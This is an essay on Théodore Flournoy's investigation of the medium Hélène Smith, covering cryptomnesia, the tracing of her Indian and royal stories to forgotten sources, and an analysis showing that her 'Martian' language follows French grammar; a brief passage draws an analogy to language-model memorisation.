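# Cryptomnesia and the invented Martian language of the Geneva séances

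## The Geneva séances and the main terms

Hélène Smith was the pseudonym of Catherine-Élise Müller (1861–1929), an employee of a Geneva trading firm who held séances in the 1890s. In them she described life on Mars, acted out what she took to be two of her past lives, and spoke and wrote a language she believed was Martian. Théodore Flournoy (1854–1920), professor of psychology at the University of Geneva, followed her séances for five years. He came to think that she had unknowingly invented all of it, partly from things she had read or heard and forgotten. Most of the evidence comes from Flournoy. *From India to the Planet Mars* (Flournoy, 1900) draws on his own notes, those of two other séance hosts, Smith's letters, and long talks with her and her mother.

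Smith's father, a merchant from Hungary, spoke Hungarian, German, French, Italian and Spanish fluently, understood English fairly well, and knew Latin and a little Greek. Smith did not share his taste for languages, and hated the German lessons she took for three years. At fifteen she entered the firm as an apprentice, and by the time Flournoy met her she ran a department there, working nearly eleven hours a day, mostly on her feet, with one week's holiday a year. The firm was a silk shop, according to *Catherine-Élise Muller (Hélène Smith)*, an article in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia.

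In the winter of 1891–92 an acquaintance lent Hélène Smith a book on spiritism, the belief that the dead survive, send messages through gifted people called mediums, and return to earth in new bodies. She joined a spiritist circle in February 1892, and within half a dozen weekly meetings she was seeing figures in the dark and writing with her eyes closed. Auguste Lemaître, who taught at the Collège de Genève, met her in the spring of 1894 and invited Flournoy to a sitting that December. She described events in Flournoy's family from before his birth, and he left hoping he had at last found something science could not explain. Psi Encyclopedia relates that he later discovered an old connection between their families, through which she could have learned at least some of what she told him.

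### What happened at a sitting

The sitters gathered round a table in a darkened room with their hands on the wood. The first signs came after anything from a few seconds to a quarter of an hour. Smith felt sad or cold, or wanted to laugh, and could not say why. She might stop seeing one of the sitters, or part of one. In March 1895, for example, she could no longer see Flournoy's left middle finger or the bunch of keys he then put on it. If someone asked her to raise her right hand, she raised the left and insisted that it was the right. Then the visions began, and she described them aloud while raps on the table spelled out explanations.

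Until early 1895, Smith stayed more or less awake during the séances. Flournoy then began testing the feeling and movement in her hands, which no spiritist would have done to a medium. Four days after his second round of tests, she fell completely asleep at a sitting for the first time. From then on she usually went into full trance and remembered nothing when she woke. Flournoy admitted that he had probably hastened the change. A sitting with full trance lasted two or three hours and ended with several false awakenings before Smith really woke, when she always asked what time it was.

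Nearly every sitting featured Smith's "spirit guide" Leopold, supposedly the ghost of Joseph Balsamo, the eighteenth-century adventurer who called himself Count Cagliostro. His messages came at first through the table, then, at Flournoy's suggestion, through movements of Smith's finger, and from September 1895 through automatic writing, which the hand produces without the writer's intending it. The change to writing took a struggle of nearly twenty minutes over the pencil. Smith always held a pencil between her index and middle fingers, but as Leopold she held it between thumb and index finger, wrote a larger and neater hand, and used old spellings such as *j'aurois* for *j'aurais*. Finally, Leopold spoke in a deep bass voice with an Italian accent, although he ignored anyone who addressed him in Italian. Flournoy considered Leopold a side of Smith's character, the cautious and rather prudish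 side that had always looked after her.

Esenale, rather than Leopold, translated the Martian. The circle identified him with Alexis Mirbel, the dead seventeen-year-old son of one of the sitters. Alexis supposedly knew both languages because he had been reborn on Mars and had died there too. At a signal from Smith's arm, Flournoy laid his hand on her forehead and spoke Esenale's name. In a soft, slow voice she then repeated a Martian sentence and gave the French for each word in turn. The first sentence translated this way, on 2 November 1896, was *dodé né ci haudan té méche métiche Astané ké dé mé véche*, which Smith had taken down from her visions about six weeks earlier. *Dodé* meant "this", *né* "is", *ci* "the" and *haudan* "house", and the whole sentence meant "this is the house of the great man Astané, whom you have seen". Flournoy now had a text in two languages, and he could see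 that the Martian kept the word order and grammar of French, a pattern this report calls word-for-word replacement.

### The three cycles

Many of Smith's visions were complete in one evening. Others continued in installments for years, and Flournoy sorted these into three cycles, which he also called romances.

The Martian cycle began in November 1894, apparently in response to a remark of Lemaître's. It has no plot. Smith described travelling to Mars through coloured fog and seeing carriages with neither horses nor wheels, peach-coloured ground, men and women in the same long robes, and a family party where the guests ate off square plates with a groove for the gravy. Her host was usually Astané, a sage who owned a hand-held flying machine and a pet with one green eye and a head like a cabbage. She painted several of these scenes. The spoken language appeared in February 1896 and a Martian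 alphabet in August 1897. Flournoy was struck that she said nothing about the canals that astronomers then thought they saw on Mars, and almost nothing about government, trade or religion. He thought a sensible child of ten or twelve would produce something similar if told to invent a world as different as possible from ours.

In the Indian cycle, Smith had lived five centuries earlier as Simandini, the daughter of an Arab sheik and the eleventh wife of Sivrouka Nayaka, a prince who ruled Kanara in India and built the fortress of Tchandraguiri in 1401. The story also made Flournoy the reincarnation of Sivrouka, which embarrassed him. Smith acted this story more than she described it. On 10 March 1895 she moved silently about the room as though men were dragging her to her husband's funeral pyre, seemed to climb it, and sank down sobbing with her face in a couch until her breathing stopped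 for some seconds. Gentler scenes included a pet monkey, the palace gardens, and a love letter whose contents she refused to reveal even after waking. As Simandini she also spoke and chanted in "Hindoo", a mixture of real Sanskrit fragments and Sanskrit-sounding syllables, here called Sanskritoid. Flournoy found this cycle much harder to explain than the Martian one because it contained some real history and Sanskrit.

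In the royal cycle, Smith was supposed to be the reincarnation of Marie Antoinette, returned to a humble station as punishment for her sins. As the queen, she received Cagliostro, gossiped about Versailles, and recognised two of the sitters as the Duke of Orléans and the Marquis de Mirabeau. Both men played along, sometimes through whole dinners. Smith normally ate little, but as the queen she consumed astonishing amounts of food and wine, then woke up hungry and believing she had not yet dined. On the first such evenings she smoked a cigarette. After someone pointed out the anachronism, she no longer seemed to know what a cigarette was at later dinners and took imaginary snuff instead. She usually noticed when her companions slipped a telephone or a bicycle into the conversation, but she herself anachronistically talked of centimetres. Her handwriting as the queen was rounded and regular,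 unlike Marie Antoinette's angular scrawl.

### Flournoy's book and the question of fraud

Flournoy's study is dated 1900, though Rosenberg (2000), in *Speaking Martian*, places its publication in late 1899. An English translation followed within months. Flournoy attributed Smith's stories to several causes. Emotional shocks, some of them in childhood, had split off parts of her mental life. The séances then shaped those parts, because a medium in trance readily takes up hints from the people around her. Forgotten memories supplied whatever was true in the stories. Flournoy did not think that memory explained everything, and he said of the Martian cycle that old material had been "recombined and moulded in a very original fashion". He traced part of the Indian story to an old history of India by De Marlès, but he could not establish where the Sanskrit came from. He also believed that he had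 found "a little telekinesis and telepathy" in her. Few psychologists would agree now, but his belief shows that he did not reject the spirit explanation simply because it was strange.

Several things persuaded Flournoy that Smith was not consciously cheating. She took no money, her employers and her old pastor thought highly of her, and she had no memory of her trances. Her right-hand grip averaged 26.5 kilograms before one sitting and 5.7 kilograms a few minutes after she woke. A device that pressed on her finger hurt at under 30 grams before the sitting, but afterwards it caused no pain even at its limit of 100 grams. Both readings were close to normal an hour later. Leopold's script also does not resemble Cagliostro's handwriting, which an impostor could have copied from a facsimile in the Geneva public library. Flournoy also doubted that an intelligent adult would spend her time on anything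 as childish as the Martian stories.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The measurements fit a real trance, but a person can choose to squeeze feebly and not to flinch, and the measurements couldn't show what Smith did at home between sittings. The absence of payment rules out money as a motive but not admiration, which she received in plenty. In one Geneva drawing room, Flournoy saw her framed portrait on the table next to a head of Christ. The unused facsimile is better evidence of sincerity, because copying it would have been easy and would have impressed everyone. Her later conduct also suggests that she was a believer who changed her mind. She rejected Flournoy's explanation when the book came out, and then, according to Psi Encyclopedia, gradually stopped believing in the Martian and Indian stories herself, though she maintained to the end that she had been Marie Antoinette.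 None of this is proof, and the doubt affects some conclusions more than others. If Smith took a name from a book, that is true whether or not she was honest, but the claim that she had forgotten the book depends on her good faith.

The psychologists Frederic Myers and Théodule Ribot praised the study, as Carlos Alvarado notes, while several believers in life after death attacked it. Smith barred Flournoy from her séances, and the two fell out over the royalties. He eventually divided them between her and a psychology journal he had founded. An American spiritualist gave her an income that let her leave the firm, and she spent much of the rest of her life painting, mostly religious subjects.

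### Cryptomnesia, glossolalia and the terms for language models

Cryptomnesia is the return of a forgotten memory that the person takes for something new or for a message from outside. The word joins the Greek for "hidden" and "memory", and Flournoy usually gets the credit for coining it. In one of his examples, a clerk at Smith's workplace asked her where a missing pattern was. She answered without thinking that it had gone to a certain customer, saw the number 18 before her in black figures about eight or ten inches high, and added that this was eighteen days ago. The clerk smiled, because customers had to return patterns within three days. Smith did not remember the loan and assumed she was wrong, but the firm's records showed that she was right. Flournoy inferred that she had once noticed the loan and forgotten it. This is by far the most likely explanation, though the records could confirm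 only the date, not that she had ever known it.

Spiritists also spoke of buried memories, but they meant memories of a previous life. Flournoy used "cryptomnesia" for buried memories from the person's present life, and the word still has that meaning. Source monitoring is a person's judgement of where a memory or idea came from, and this judgement fails in cryptomnesia. Source tracing, by contrast, is an investigator's work of finding the earlier text from which a later product was drawn.

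Glossolalia, or "speaking in tongues", is fluent speech in a language that the speaker does not know or has made up. Rosenberg traces the term to Paul's First Letter to the Corinthians, where it refers to inspired speech that nobody recognises as a human language. Flournoy treated Smith's Martian as a constructed language rather than ecstatic babble because its words kept their meanings from one text to another, whereas religious glossolalia often has no fixed meanings.

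The remaining terms concern language models, the computer programs behind today's chatbots. A model learns to predict words from an enormous body of text, called its training data. Regurgitation is when a model reproduces a passage of that text word for word or nearly so. A persona is the character a model presents in conversation, including its traits and manner of speaking. A user can often create a new one with a single sentence of instruction. Smith's case raises two questions about models. The first is whether a new persona is anything more than recombined reading, which is largely what Flournoy thought Leopold and Astané were. The second is whether a model can copy text without detecting it, in which case asking the model if a passage is its own would tell us no more than asking Smith did.

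## The search for the books behind the stories

Smith's Indian story was the best place to look for a book because it contained a few facts that almost nobody in Geneva could have known. The facts came from Leopold in April 1895. On the 7th he set the story in "the city of Tchandraguiri in Kanaraau", said the last word had a letter too many, corrected it to Kanara, and added that he meant the fifteenth century. A week later he gave the year as 1401 and the prince's name as Sivrouka Nayaka. Flournoy and the other sitters immediately consulted reference books.

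### A prince unknown to the historians

The first dictionary they opened connected Kanara with the Malabar coast and had nothing on the other names. A geographical dictionary listed three Tchandraguiris: a hill, a river, and a small town in the North Arcot district of Madras. The town had a hilltop citadel much like the one in Smith's visions, but it dated only from 1510 and was far from Kanara. Sivrouka appeared in no encyclopedia or biographical dictionary.

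Flournoy then tried historians and orientalists. One showed him a large bookcase of works on India, all about the north. Another thought Sivrouka an improbable name for a Hindu. A third analysed the story carefully and found that Mangalore, where Smith set some of her scenes, was right for the period, but that Madras, where she set others, did not exist before the seventeenth century. The king of the region in 1402 was called Bukkha. This scholar thought the story probably didn't come from a novel, because a novelist who cared about local colour would have used the everyday title *naïk*, not the Sanskrit *Nayaka*, and would not have let a wife address her husband by name.

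Flournoy kept looking in the libraries open to him, and one day he came by accident on De Marlès's six-volume history of India, published in Paris in 1828. De Marlès wrote that Tchandraguiri meant "Mountain of the Moon" and was a vast fortress, which the rajah Sivrouka Nayaka had built in 1401. He added that Sivrouka and his successors were Jains, and praised the women of Kanara as reputedly the most beautiful in Hindustan. Flournoy, whom Leopold had cast as Sivrouka, joked that he reread these lines twenty times and felt new life in his veins.

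The Sanskrit scholar Auguste Barth soon looked up De Marlès's history at the library of the Institute in Paris and reported that nobody could have written a worse one, even in 1828. De Marlès gave no source for his statement about Sivrouka, and his fourth volume, which covered the twelfth to the sixteenth centuries, mentioned neither the prince nor the fortress. Barth knew of another Tchandraguiri, in South Kanara, with an early fifteenth-century inscription in its citadel, so the place and the period were at least consistent. A professor at Liège searched two older English works for De Marlès's source and found nothing. Flournoy suspected that it was an English translation of the Persian historian Ferishta, but he knew of no copy in Geneva and asked his readers for help.

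De Marlès may have been wrong. A ruler called Sivappa Nayaka did conquer Kanara, but he lived in the seventeenth century, and he subdued the local Jain princes rather than being one of them. If De Marlès garbled this man's name and dated him more than two hundred years too early, the mistake helps show where the story came from. Someone who really remembered life at Tchandraguiri in 1401 would have no reason to remember a prince from the 1600s, but someone who had come across De Marlès's sentence would repeat the prince with the same wrong date.

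Leopold wrote *Nayaka* where De Marlès had *Nayaca*, and he dropped a letter from Tchandraguiri. Flournoy thought these differences trivial. The word before, *Sivrouka*, ends with the same sound and would have prompted the *k*. *Kanaraau* looks like the slip of a hurried writer who has already begun the next phrase, *au quinzième siècle* ("in the fifteenth century"). Flournoy also warned against thinking of forgotten memories as photographs, since childhood memories often come back in dreams with some details changed. This is reasonable, though it lets the theory explain small mismatches as easily as matches.

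He found further echoes of De Marlès in the visions. Smith had seen people building something on a hill, with holes instead of windows, which suggests a fortress and the "Mountain of the Moon", and she had remarked that the women there were good-looking. These resemblances add little, because a fort on a hill and handsome women would suit almost any romance about India. The gaps in her knowledge are more informative. The checkable facts in her story all appear in two short passages of De Marlès, one naming Kanara and the other giving the fortress, the year and the prince, and her knowledge seems to have gone no further. The next sentence of De Marlès gives Sivrouka's religion, yet Smith had Simandini perform her devotions before a Buddhist image. It seems more likely that she glimpsed a page or overheard a few lines than that she studied the book.

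### Two dusty copies and a denial

Flournoy knew of two copies of the history in Geneva, both covered with dust. One belonged to the Société de Lecture, a private association that neither Smith's family nor their friends had ever joined. The other was in the Public Library, where readers rarely asked for it. He could not show when, where or how Smith had come across either. He tried to get the answer from her while she was in a trance, but Leopold always intervened and insisted that Simandini, the Sanskrit and everything else were authentic.

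Smith rejected the theory, which exasperated her. She said she had never studied Indian history or read or heard anything about it, and had not known De Marlès's name until she learned of Flournoy's suspicion. Flournoy conceded that the idea that she had come across the passage in any ordinary way seemed "a trifle absurd", and that it was wisest to leave the matter open. If he had to choose, he preferred to think she had heard someone read parts of the book aloud when she was young, perhaps at home or at a friend's house.

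Her denial doesn't help much either way, since she would have said the same thing if she had never seen the book, had forgotten it, or was lying. The dusty copies are a more serious difficulty, but Flournoy may have conceded too much. He knew of two copies, though others may have existed, and a history published seventy years earlier in the language of the city could easily have been in a private home. A magazine or a schoolbook could also have borrowed the lines.

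Flournoy took the spiritists' rule for such cases from Alexandre Aksakoff, one of their most famous writers. Aksakoff had studied a message, rapped out at a table, that turned out to be in a printed book the medium could not easily have seen. He accepted that the message came from the book but refused to believe that the medium had learned its contents by natural means, so he concluded that some occult process was involved. Flournoy copied out this declaration, swapped the words "natural" and "occult", and adopted the result as his own view of Smith and De Marlès.

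Flournoy admitted that where nobody could produce material proof, the choice came down to personal taste. He understated his case. People forget where they learned things every day, and investigators of other cases have sometimes found proof that a person once read the forgotten text. Both men were making an assumption, but Flournoy's relied on something known to happen, while nobody had comparable evidence that a spirit could read a closed book.

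Flournoy also considered occult explanations. Leopold might have read the closed volume, Smith might have picked up the passage from an unknown reader's mind or seen it by clairvoyance, or a mischievous spirit might have been playing tricks. Under all of these explanations, the words still came from De Marlès. Under the reincarnation theory, they came from Smith's memory of a past life. Flournoy asked defenders of that theory why, in that case, her choice of facts and even her spelling coincided with those of one bad French historian.

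### What the critics replied

In 1901 the Société d'Études Psychiques de Genève published *Autour "Des Indes à la planète Mars"*, a brochure against Flournoy's book. According to Shamdasani's *Encountering Hélène*, Flournoy answered it at length in a follow-up study, *Nouvelles observations*. The two sides knew each other well. The society's vice-president, Professor Cuendet, had organised one of Smith's séance circles, and Flournoy (1900) thanked him for documents and sensible remarks in *Des Indes à la planète Mars*, the French original of the book.

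F. C. S. Schiller, a philosopher who greatly admired the book, raised two objections that were harder to dismiss than Smith's indignation. Shamdasani quotes them from Schiller's review in the journal *Mind*. Schiller thought Flournoy had not explained why such cases so persistently take a spiritist form, or why a medium's memory should bring up obscure facts that look like evidence when ordinary association would bring up commonplace ones. Reviewing the follow-up study in 1903, Schiller wrote that he saw little to choose between the subliminal mind and spiritism.

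The spiritist form is easier to explain in Smith's case, since she had read a spiritist book and spent years among people who expected spirits. The choice of obscure facts is harder to explain. Part of the answer is that her memory also produced plenty of commonplace material. Flournoy attributed the funeral pyre and the prostrations to school recitations, engravings, and newspaper articles about the burning of widows, and nobody thought these worth a search. The obscure facts stood out because everything around them was ordinary. This does not explain why she retained those few lines when she must have forgotten thousands of others.

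There is also a danger that cryptomnesia can explain anything. If a match counts as evidence for it, and neither a denial nor a missing copy counts against it, it is hard to see what could disprove it. Flournoy did name one discovery that would have changed his mind about De Marlès, an inscription or old book that mentioned Simandini and her household as well as Sivrouka. De Marlès could then no longer be the source, and the question would become whether Smith could have known the older work.

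### The Sanskrit grammar

The scraps of real Sanskrit in Simandini's speech could not have come from a history of India. Flournoy had long imagined that Smith, as a child, lived near an Indian student and overheard him reading aloud, but Indian scholars were rare in Geneva and he found no trace of one. By 1900 he had come to think that she had seen Sanskrit in print. She pronounced some words with a French *u*, a sound that Sanskrit lacks, as someone might who had only read them.

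Her handwriting suggested the same thing. In her letters and notes, she occasionally replaced a French letter or a numeral with a Sanskrit one. She knew the shapes of some individual characters, including the vowels *a* and *e* and the numerals, but apparently not how to combine them into words. Flournoy pointed out that this was about what a curious person would remember after looking at the opening pages of a grammar for a few moments. The vowels usually come first in the alphabet and the numerals have their own line, while the complicated joined characters are much harder to remember. He guessed that someone in a spiritist circle had shown her a grammar or a dictionary just after a séance, when she was still highly suggestible. He acknowledged that he had no direct evidence for this.

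Later accounts mention such a book. According to Psi Encyclopedia, Flournoy argued that Smith might have looked at a Sanskrit grammar owned by someone who hosted some of her séances. Herald's *Theodore Flournoy*, a magazine article, places an elementary grammar "in the very room" where she sat. The article calls for some caution because it also credits De Marlès with the story of Sivrouka's wife, whom he never mentioned. Still, Sanskrit grammars must have been uncommon in Geneva homes, and one owned by a séance host is much better evidence than Flournoy had in 1900. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had established which grammar it was, whether it was already there when her first Sanskrit appeared in 1895, and whether it contained the words she used.

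The physiologist Charles Richet rejected the explanation. According to Psi Encyclopedia, he thought a medium occupied with her sittings had far too little time to master Sanskrit from a book. But Flournoy never supposed that Smith had learned Sanskrit. He needed to account for only some isolated letters and a small stock of words, and she might have learned the letters, at least, in a few minutes. In 1963, the Indian philosopher C. T. K. Chari took a view closer to Flournoy's. He thought that Smith probably knew some genuine Sanskrit words and that her subconscious had made up other parts of the speech.

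### An engraving from Dumas

Flournoy had a witness who had shown Smith the source of Leopold's identity, but he had no such witness for the Indian story. Mme B. was an experienced spiritist who belonged to Smith's first circle. She had also attended séances at another Geneva house, where Joseph Balsamo was one of the most frequent spirits. She sometimes invited Smith to private sittings, which nobody recorded.

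At one of these sittings, in 1892 or 1893, Smith saw Leopold point with a wand at a decanter. This reminded Mme B. of a famous scene in *Memoirs of a Physician*, a novel by Alexandre Dumas, in which Balsamo uses a decanter of water to show the young Marie Antoinette her future. After the sitting she took an engraving of the scene out of a drawer, showed it to Smith, and told her that the spirit was certainly Balsamo. Leopold had never claimed to be Balsamo before, but soon afterwards he dictated through the table that this was his real name.

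Mme B. also suggested that Smith had once been Lorenza Feliciani, the magician's medium in the novel. Smith believed this for several weeks, until an acquaintance objected, wrongly, that Lorenza had never existed outside Dumas's novel. Cagliostro's real wife had that name. According to a message from the table on 30 January 1894, Smith had been Marie Antoinette, the other figure in the engraving. Flournoy strongly suspected that the engraving had inspired both roles.

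Smith saw the wand and the decanter before Mme B. opened the drawer, so they can't have come from the engraving. Either Smith already knew the scene from somewhere else, or Mme B. read too much into the decanter. There is also no evidence that Smith had read the novel. The engraving is a poor example of cryptomnesia, because the roles could develop without her forgetting it. Mme B. had told her who Leopold was, and Smith only had to accept the suggestion. A portrait of Cagliostro over Smith's fireplace may also have helped with the performance. When Leopold spoke through her, her throat swelled into a double chin like Cagliostro's. Flournoy did not record when she hung the portrait, and he never found out where the name Leopold came from.

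### Family talk and an aunt's missing teeth

Conversation could also be a source. At Flournoy's house on 3 March 1895, Smith saw an old lady with a hooked nose, small, close-set eyes, only three teeth and a malicious smile. She then took on the lady's character, gazed fondly at a portrait of Flournoy's mother, and stammered that she had liked this one and had never liked the other. Her hand wrote "Mademoiselle Vignier", but none of the sitters understood the scene.

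The name belonged to a dead aunt of Flournoy's uncle by marriage. She had indeed stammered and had a few prominent teeth. The same artist had painted Flournoy's mother and her sister when both were engaged, and Mlle Vignier admired the first portrait and disliked the second. Flournoy then learned that Smith's mother had been in touch with his mother's family in those years, through Mlle Vignier's only sister. He thought Smith had almost certainly heard her mother tell stories about these people. In a September 1895 letter to the American psychologist William James, which Shamdasani quotes, he wrote that he had found the same kind of contact for all five or six of his dead relatives whom Smith had described.

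The mistakes in the portrait support him. Mlle Vignier's eyes were large and wide apart. Her nephew said that she was lively but not at all malicious, though people who knew her slightly could easily have thought she was malicious. Smith's portrait therefore matched her reputation better than her actual character, as one would expect if it came from gossip. However, no one could recall the conversation in which Smith supposedly heard it.

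### The signatures of a mayor and a priest

The most striking match came late, in a séance at Flournoy's house on 12 February 1899. Smith saw a village above some vineyards and a little old man in buckled shoes and a large felt hat. After the usual struggle over how to hold the pen, her hand slowly wrote "Chaumontet, syndic", the title of a village mayor. She read the name Chessenaz on a signpost and heard the old man say he had been in office in 1839. Leopold told Flournoy to compare the signature. Flournoy found Chessenaz on the map, a small village in Haute-Savoie, 26 kilometres from Geneva. At a sitting in March, Smith's hand also wrote the signature of the mayor's friend, a curé (parish priest) named Burnier.

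Flournoy wrote to the village, and the mayor replied that a Jean Chaumontet had been syndic in 1838–39 and André Burnier curé from 1824 to 1841. He enclosed a payment order of July 1838 that both men had signed. Flournoy printed the signatures beside Smith's and found the likeness "quite remarkable". In May her hand wrote a formal certificate in the curé's name, crossed it out in disgust over a faulty signature, and spent seven minutes on a second copy.

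Flournoy supposed that Smith had once seen papers with these signatures. She replied that even if she had visited Chessenaz, she would hardly have consulted its archives. But her family had once had relatives in that part of Savoy, and a cousin still lived at Frangy, the nearest sizeable town. Smith had visited Frangy about twelve years earlier, along a road whose scenery matched parts of her vision. Burnier had also signed every birth, marriage and death certificate in Chessenaz for sixteen years. Many families must have kept papers with his signature, so she could have seen one without visiting an archive. A single sheet like the payment order would have given her both names, both signatures and roughly the right year.

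One weakness is that the resemblance rests on Flournoy's own judgment. Nobody mixed Smith's signatures with those of other villagers and asked a stranger to pair them. If the likeness is real, though, it raises a problem for the spiritists. Flournoy asked why a dead man who borrows somebody else's hand should write as he did when he was alive. If spirits do write that way, Cagliostro and Marie Antoinette should have done so too, yet their scripts in Smith's hand looked nothing like the originals. Forgotten papers would explain why an obscure priest's handwriting matched better than the queen's, because a Geneva family with relations in Savoy was far more likely to own a certificate signed by the priest than a letter from the queen.

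### How far each tracing goes

To trace a story fully to its source, a researcher needs evidence that the source exists, that it matches the story in specific detail, that the medium had access to it, and that she actually read, saw or heard it.

| Proposed source | Did it exist? | Does it match in detail? | Did Smith have access? | Is there evidence that she met it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marlès's history of India | Yes | Closely: fortress, province, prince and year | Possibly; Flournoy knew of two copies in Geneva | None |
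| Sanskrit grammar | Yes, by later report | Partly: separate letters, numerals and a few words | Probably, if the host already owned it | None |
| Engraving from Dumas | Yes | Partly: Balsamo and Marie Antoinette, but not the name Leopold | Yes | Yes for the engraving, none for the novel |
| Talk about Mlle Vignier | Probably | Closely, including an outsider's mistakes | Yes, through her mother | None |
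| Papers from Chessenaz | Yes, in the village archive | Closely: names, offices, year and apparently handwriting | Possibly, through relatives | None |

The engraving is the only case with all four links, and it involves the least forgetting. De Marlès is the closest textual match, but there is no evidence for the last link.

A match that close still rules out coincidence, because nobody names the same fortress, province, prince and year by luck, however many books the investigator opens before he finds them. So the names very probably came from De Marlès, or from something that repeated him. But the match would be just as close if Smith had read the lines and forgotten them, heard them from a friend or looked them up on purpose, or if Leopold could read closed books. The choice between these explanations therefore depends on how often such things happen and how far one trusts Smith. On both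 counts forgetting seems to me the best explanation, though I am less certain of that than of where the names came from.

Much of the Indian story has no known source. De Marlès mentioned neither Simandini nor her servant Adèl, and Barth knew of no inscription that did. Flournoy thought that these characters might come from some unknown book about Arabia, or that Smith's imagination might have built them around Sivrouka to tie her other ideas about the East into one story. Smith's hand first wrote the heroine's name as *Simadini*, and nine months later a voice in her ear corrected it to *Simandini*. The monkey's name, Mitidja, is easier to trace, since it is also the name of a plain near Algiers, and Smith's father had once lived in Algeria.

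In one case Flournoy saw clear signs of copying but could not find the original. In October 1895 Smith, in a half-trance, saw her Arab father hold out what she took for a pretty little sketch. She copied it slowly, looking up repeatedly at the invisible model. It was a line of Arabic meaning "the little from the friend is much". She had drawn it from left to right, though Arabic is written from right to left. Flournoy concluded that she had once seen the line somewhere and remembered it as a picture, without knowing what it said. He still had no idea where she had seen it when he published his book.

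## Martian sounds, letters and grammar compared with French

Flournoy could not find the source of the Martian language in a library, so he looked for it in the language itself. He had forty numbered texts, dated from 2 February 1896 to 4 June 1899, and a few stray words, such as *chèke* ("paper") and *chinit* ("ring"). Most of the texts were only a sentence or two long. He printed everything with the French translations because he regretted that earlier witnesses of invented speech had not done so, and readers can still check his argument against the texts. He wrote that as a linguist he was like an ass playing the flute, and he hoped that abler readers would correct him.

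### The forty texts

Smith heard most of the sentences in visions, and either wrote them down or repeated them aloud for the sitters. She spoke others in trance. Twelve of the texts exist in Martian letters, which she copied from a vision or wrote without knowing what her hand was doing. These twelve contain about 300 words, 160 of them different, and about 1,200 characters, using 21 letters.

The written texts are the most reliable, since the spelling is Smith's own. For the others, Flournoy mostly followed Esenale's pronunciation. Smith's notes of what she heard were like those of a traveller taking down an unknown language. Once she wrote *hezi darri né ciké taisse* where Esenale pronounced *êzi darié siké tès*.

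Besides the forty texts, she made rapid speeches in trance that nobody could take down in full, and most of these went untranslated. Brunet (2008), in *La glossolalie d’Hélène Smith*, quotes from the first of them, in February 1896, which begins "Mitchma mitchmou" and contains the French word *navette* ("shuttle"). Flournoy thought such speech probably had no meaning, so his description of Martian as a consistent language applies only to the short, clear sentences.

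### One sentence, word by word

The second text is the sentence that Smith took down in September 1896 and Esenale translated in November.

| Martian | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| dodé | ceci | this |
| né | est | is |
| ci | la | the |
| haudan | maison | house |
| té | du | of the |
| mess | grand | great |
| métiche | homme | man |
| Astané | Astané | Astané |
| ké | que | whom |
| dé | tu | you |
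| mé | as | have |
| véche | vu | seen |

Twelve Martian words match twelve French ones in the same order. The English translation has thirteen because *du* becomes "of the". A German version would also have twelve words, but the last two would be reversed (*gesehen hast*, "seen have"). In Hungarian, which Smith's father spoke, *tu as vu* would be the single word *láttál*.

In French, *de* ("of") and the masculine article *le* merge into *du*, but the feminine *de la* stays as two words. *De le* also stays as two words when *le* is a pronoun, as in *capable de le faire* ("capable of doing it"). The Martian texts follow the same pattern, with *té* for *du*, *ti zi* for *de la* and *ti zé umêzé* for *de le faire*. A language from another planet might happen to have contractions, but it would be very unlikely to have them in exactly the same places as French.

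Flournoy rejected the possibility that Esenale had rearranged the Martian into French order for the translation, as some schoolbooks do with Latin. His reason was that Smith had written down about half the texts weeks or months before they were translated, just as the Martians spoke them in her visions, and the word order was the same.

A harder objection is that the September sentence could have been nonsense, and Smith could have given each of its twelve words a French meaning only in November. The match would have been just as perfect. The second text can't rule this out by itself, but the later texts do, because words from the September sentence recur in them with the same meanings. In October 1897, for example, *mess métiche* again means "great man".

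The nineteenth text is a better test, because Flournoy had to print it without a translation from Esenale. Smith copied it in Martian letters from a vision on 24 October 1897. It has seventeen words, the first of them unfinished, and a reader can work out fifteen from the other texts. They make a French sentence, in French order, that means roughly "Friend, I cannot speak to you for long, as is my wish; later, farewell, farewell". The other two, *milé piri*, were still unknown when the book appeared, but Flournoy later obtained the translation *vite encore* ("quickly again"). Esenale translated some of the words only after Smith had copied the text, including *zou réche* ("later") in December 1898, so the Martian already followed French order before anyone offered a translation.

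Smith's pauses also suggest a French source. On 31 January 1897 she repeated a speech of Astané's, pausing after each short group of words. Flournoy noticed that every group except the sixth matched a half-line of verse in the French translation. The first five groups each have six syllables in French (*viens un instant vers moi*, "come towards me a moment"), half the length of an alexandrine, the classic French line. In Martian, the same groups vary from about six syllables to ten. She seems to have had French verse in mind and put Martian words to it. However, Esenale translated the speech on the same day and most of its words were new, so Smith could have improvised the verse during the translation.

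Flournoy slightly overstated the rule when he wrote that each French word always had exactly one Martian equivalent. *Ané* stands for *c'est* ("it is"), *saliné* for *j'oublie* ("I forget"), and *tivé* for *d'un* ("of a"), all pairs of words that French joins with an apostrophe and pronounces together. Similarly, *l'élément* ("the element") is *zalisé* in June 1897, while *élément* alone is *alizé* sixteen months later. The *z* is apparently a shortened form of the article *zé*, just as the French *l'* is a shortened form of *le*. This joining does not explain two other exceptions. The fourth text has an extra *ci*, and the fifteenth has no word for "my" where the French has *ma*.

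### French habits in the grammar

Martian, like French, negates a verb by putting one word before it and another after it. In the fifteenth text, *je ne me trompe pas* ("I am not mistaken") is *cé ké lé nazère ani*, with *ké* for *ne* and *ani* for *pas*. French can omit *pas* with certain verbs, including *pouvoir* ("to be able"), and the Martian for *je ne puis prononcer* ("I cannot pronounce"), earlier in the same text, also has no *ani*.

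The fifteenth text also contains Flournoy's oddest piece of evidence. The French for "when will he come back?" is *quand reviendra-t-il?*, where the *t* has no meaning and only separates the *a* of *reviendra* from the *i* of *il*. The Martian is *kévi bérimir m hed*, where *kévi* is "when", *bérimir* "will come back" and *hed* "he". The *m* has no meaning either, and it does not make the phrase easier to say, because *bérimir* already ends in a consonant. It is hard to imagine any reason for the *m* except that the French phrase has a *t* there.

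Words that sound alike in French often sound alike in Martian, even when their meanings are unrelated. *À* ("to") and *a* ("has") are both *é*. A sentence of September 1898 about a boat uses the word three times: *hed é ti zi mazêté é poviné é nini*. The French is *il a de la peine à arriver à nous* ("it has difficulty in reaching us"). The first *é* is "has", and the other two translate *à*. The sentence also uses the French idiom *avoir de la peine à*, literally "to have some trouble to".

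Martian uses *zé* for both the French article *le* ("the") and the pronoun *le* ("him" or "it"). *Ké* covers several uses of *que* that English translates with different words. It means "whom" in the sentence about Astané's house, "may" in a wish that the element should protect someone, and "how" in *ké cé êvé diviné* ("how happy I am"). *Nous nous comprenions* ("we understood each other") becomes *nini nini triménêni*, which repeats the same word as French does, whereas German would use *wir* and *uns*.

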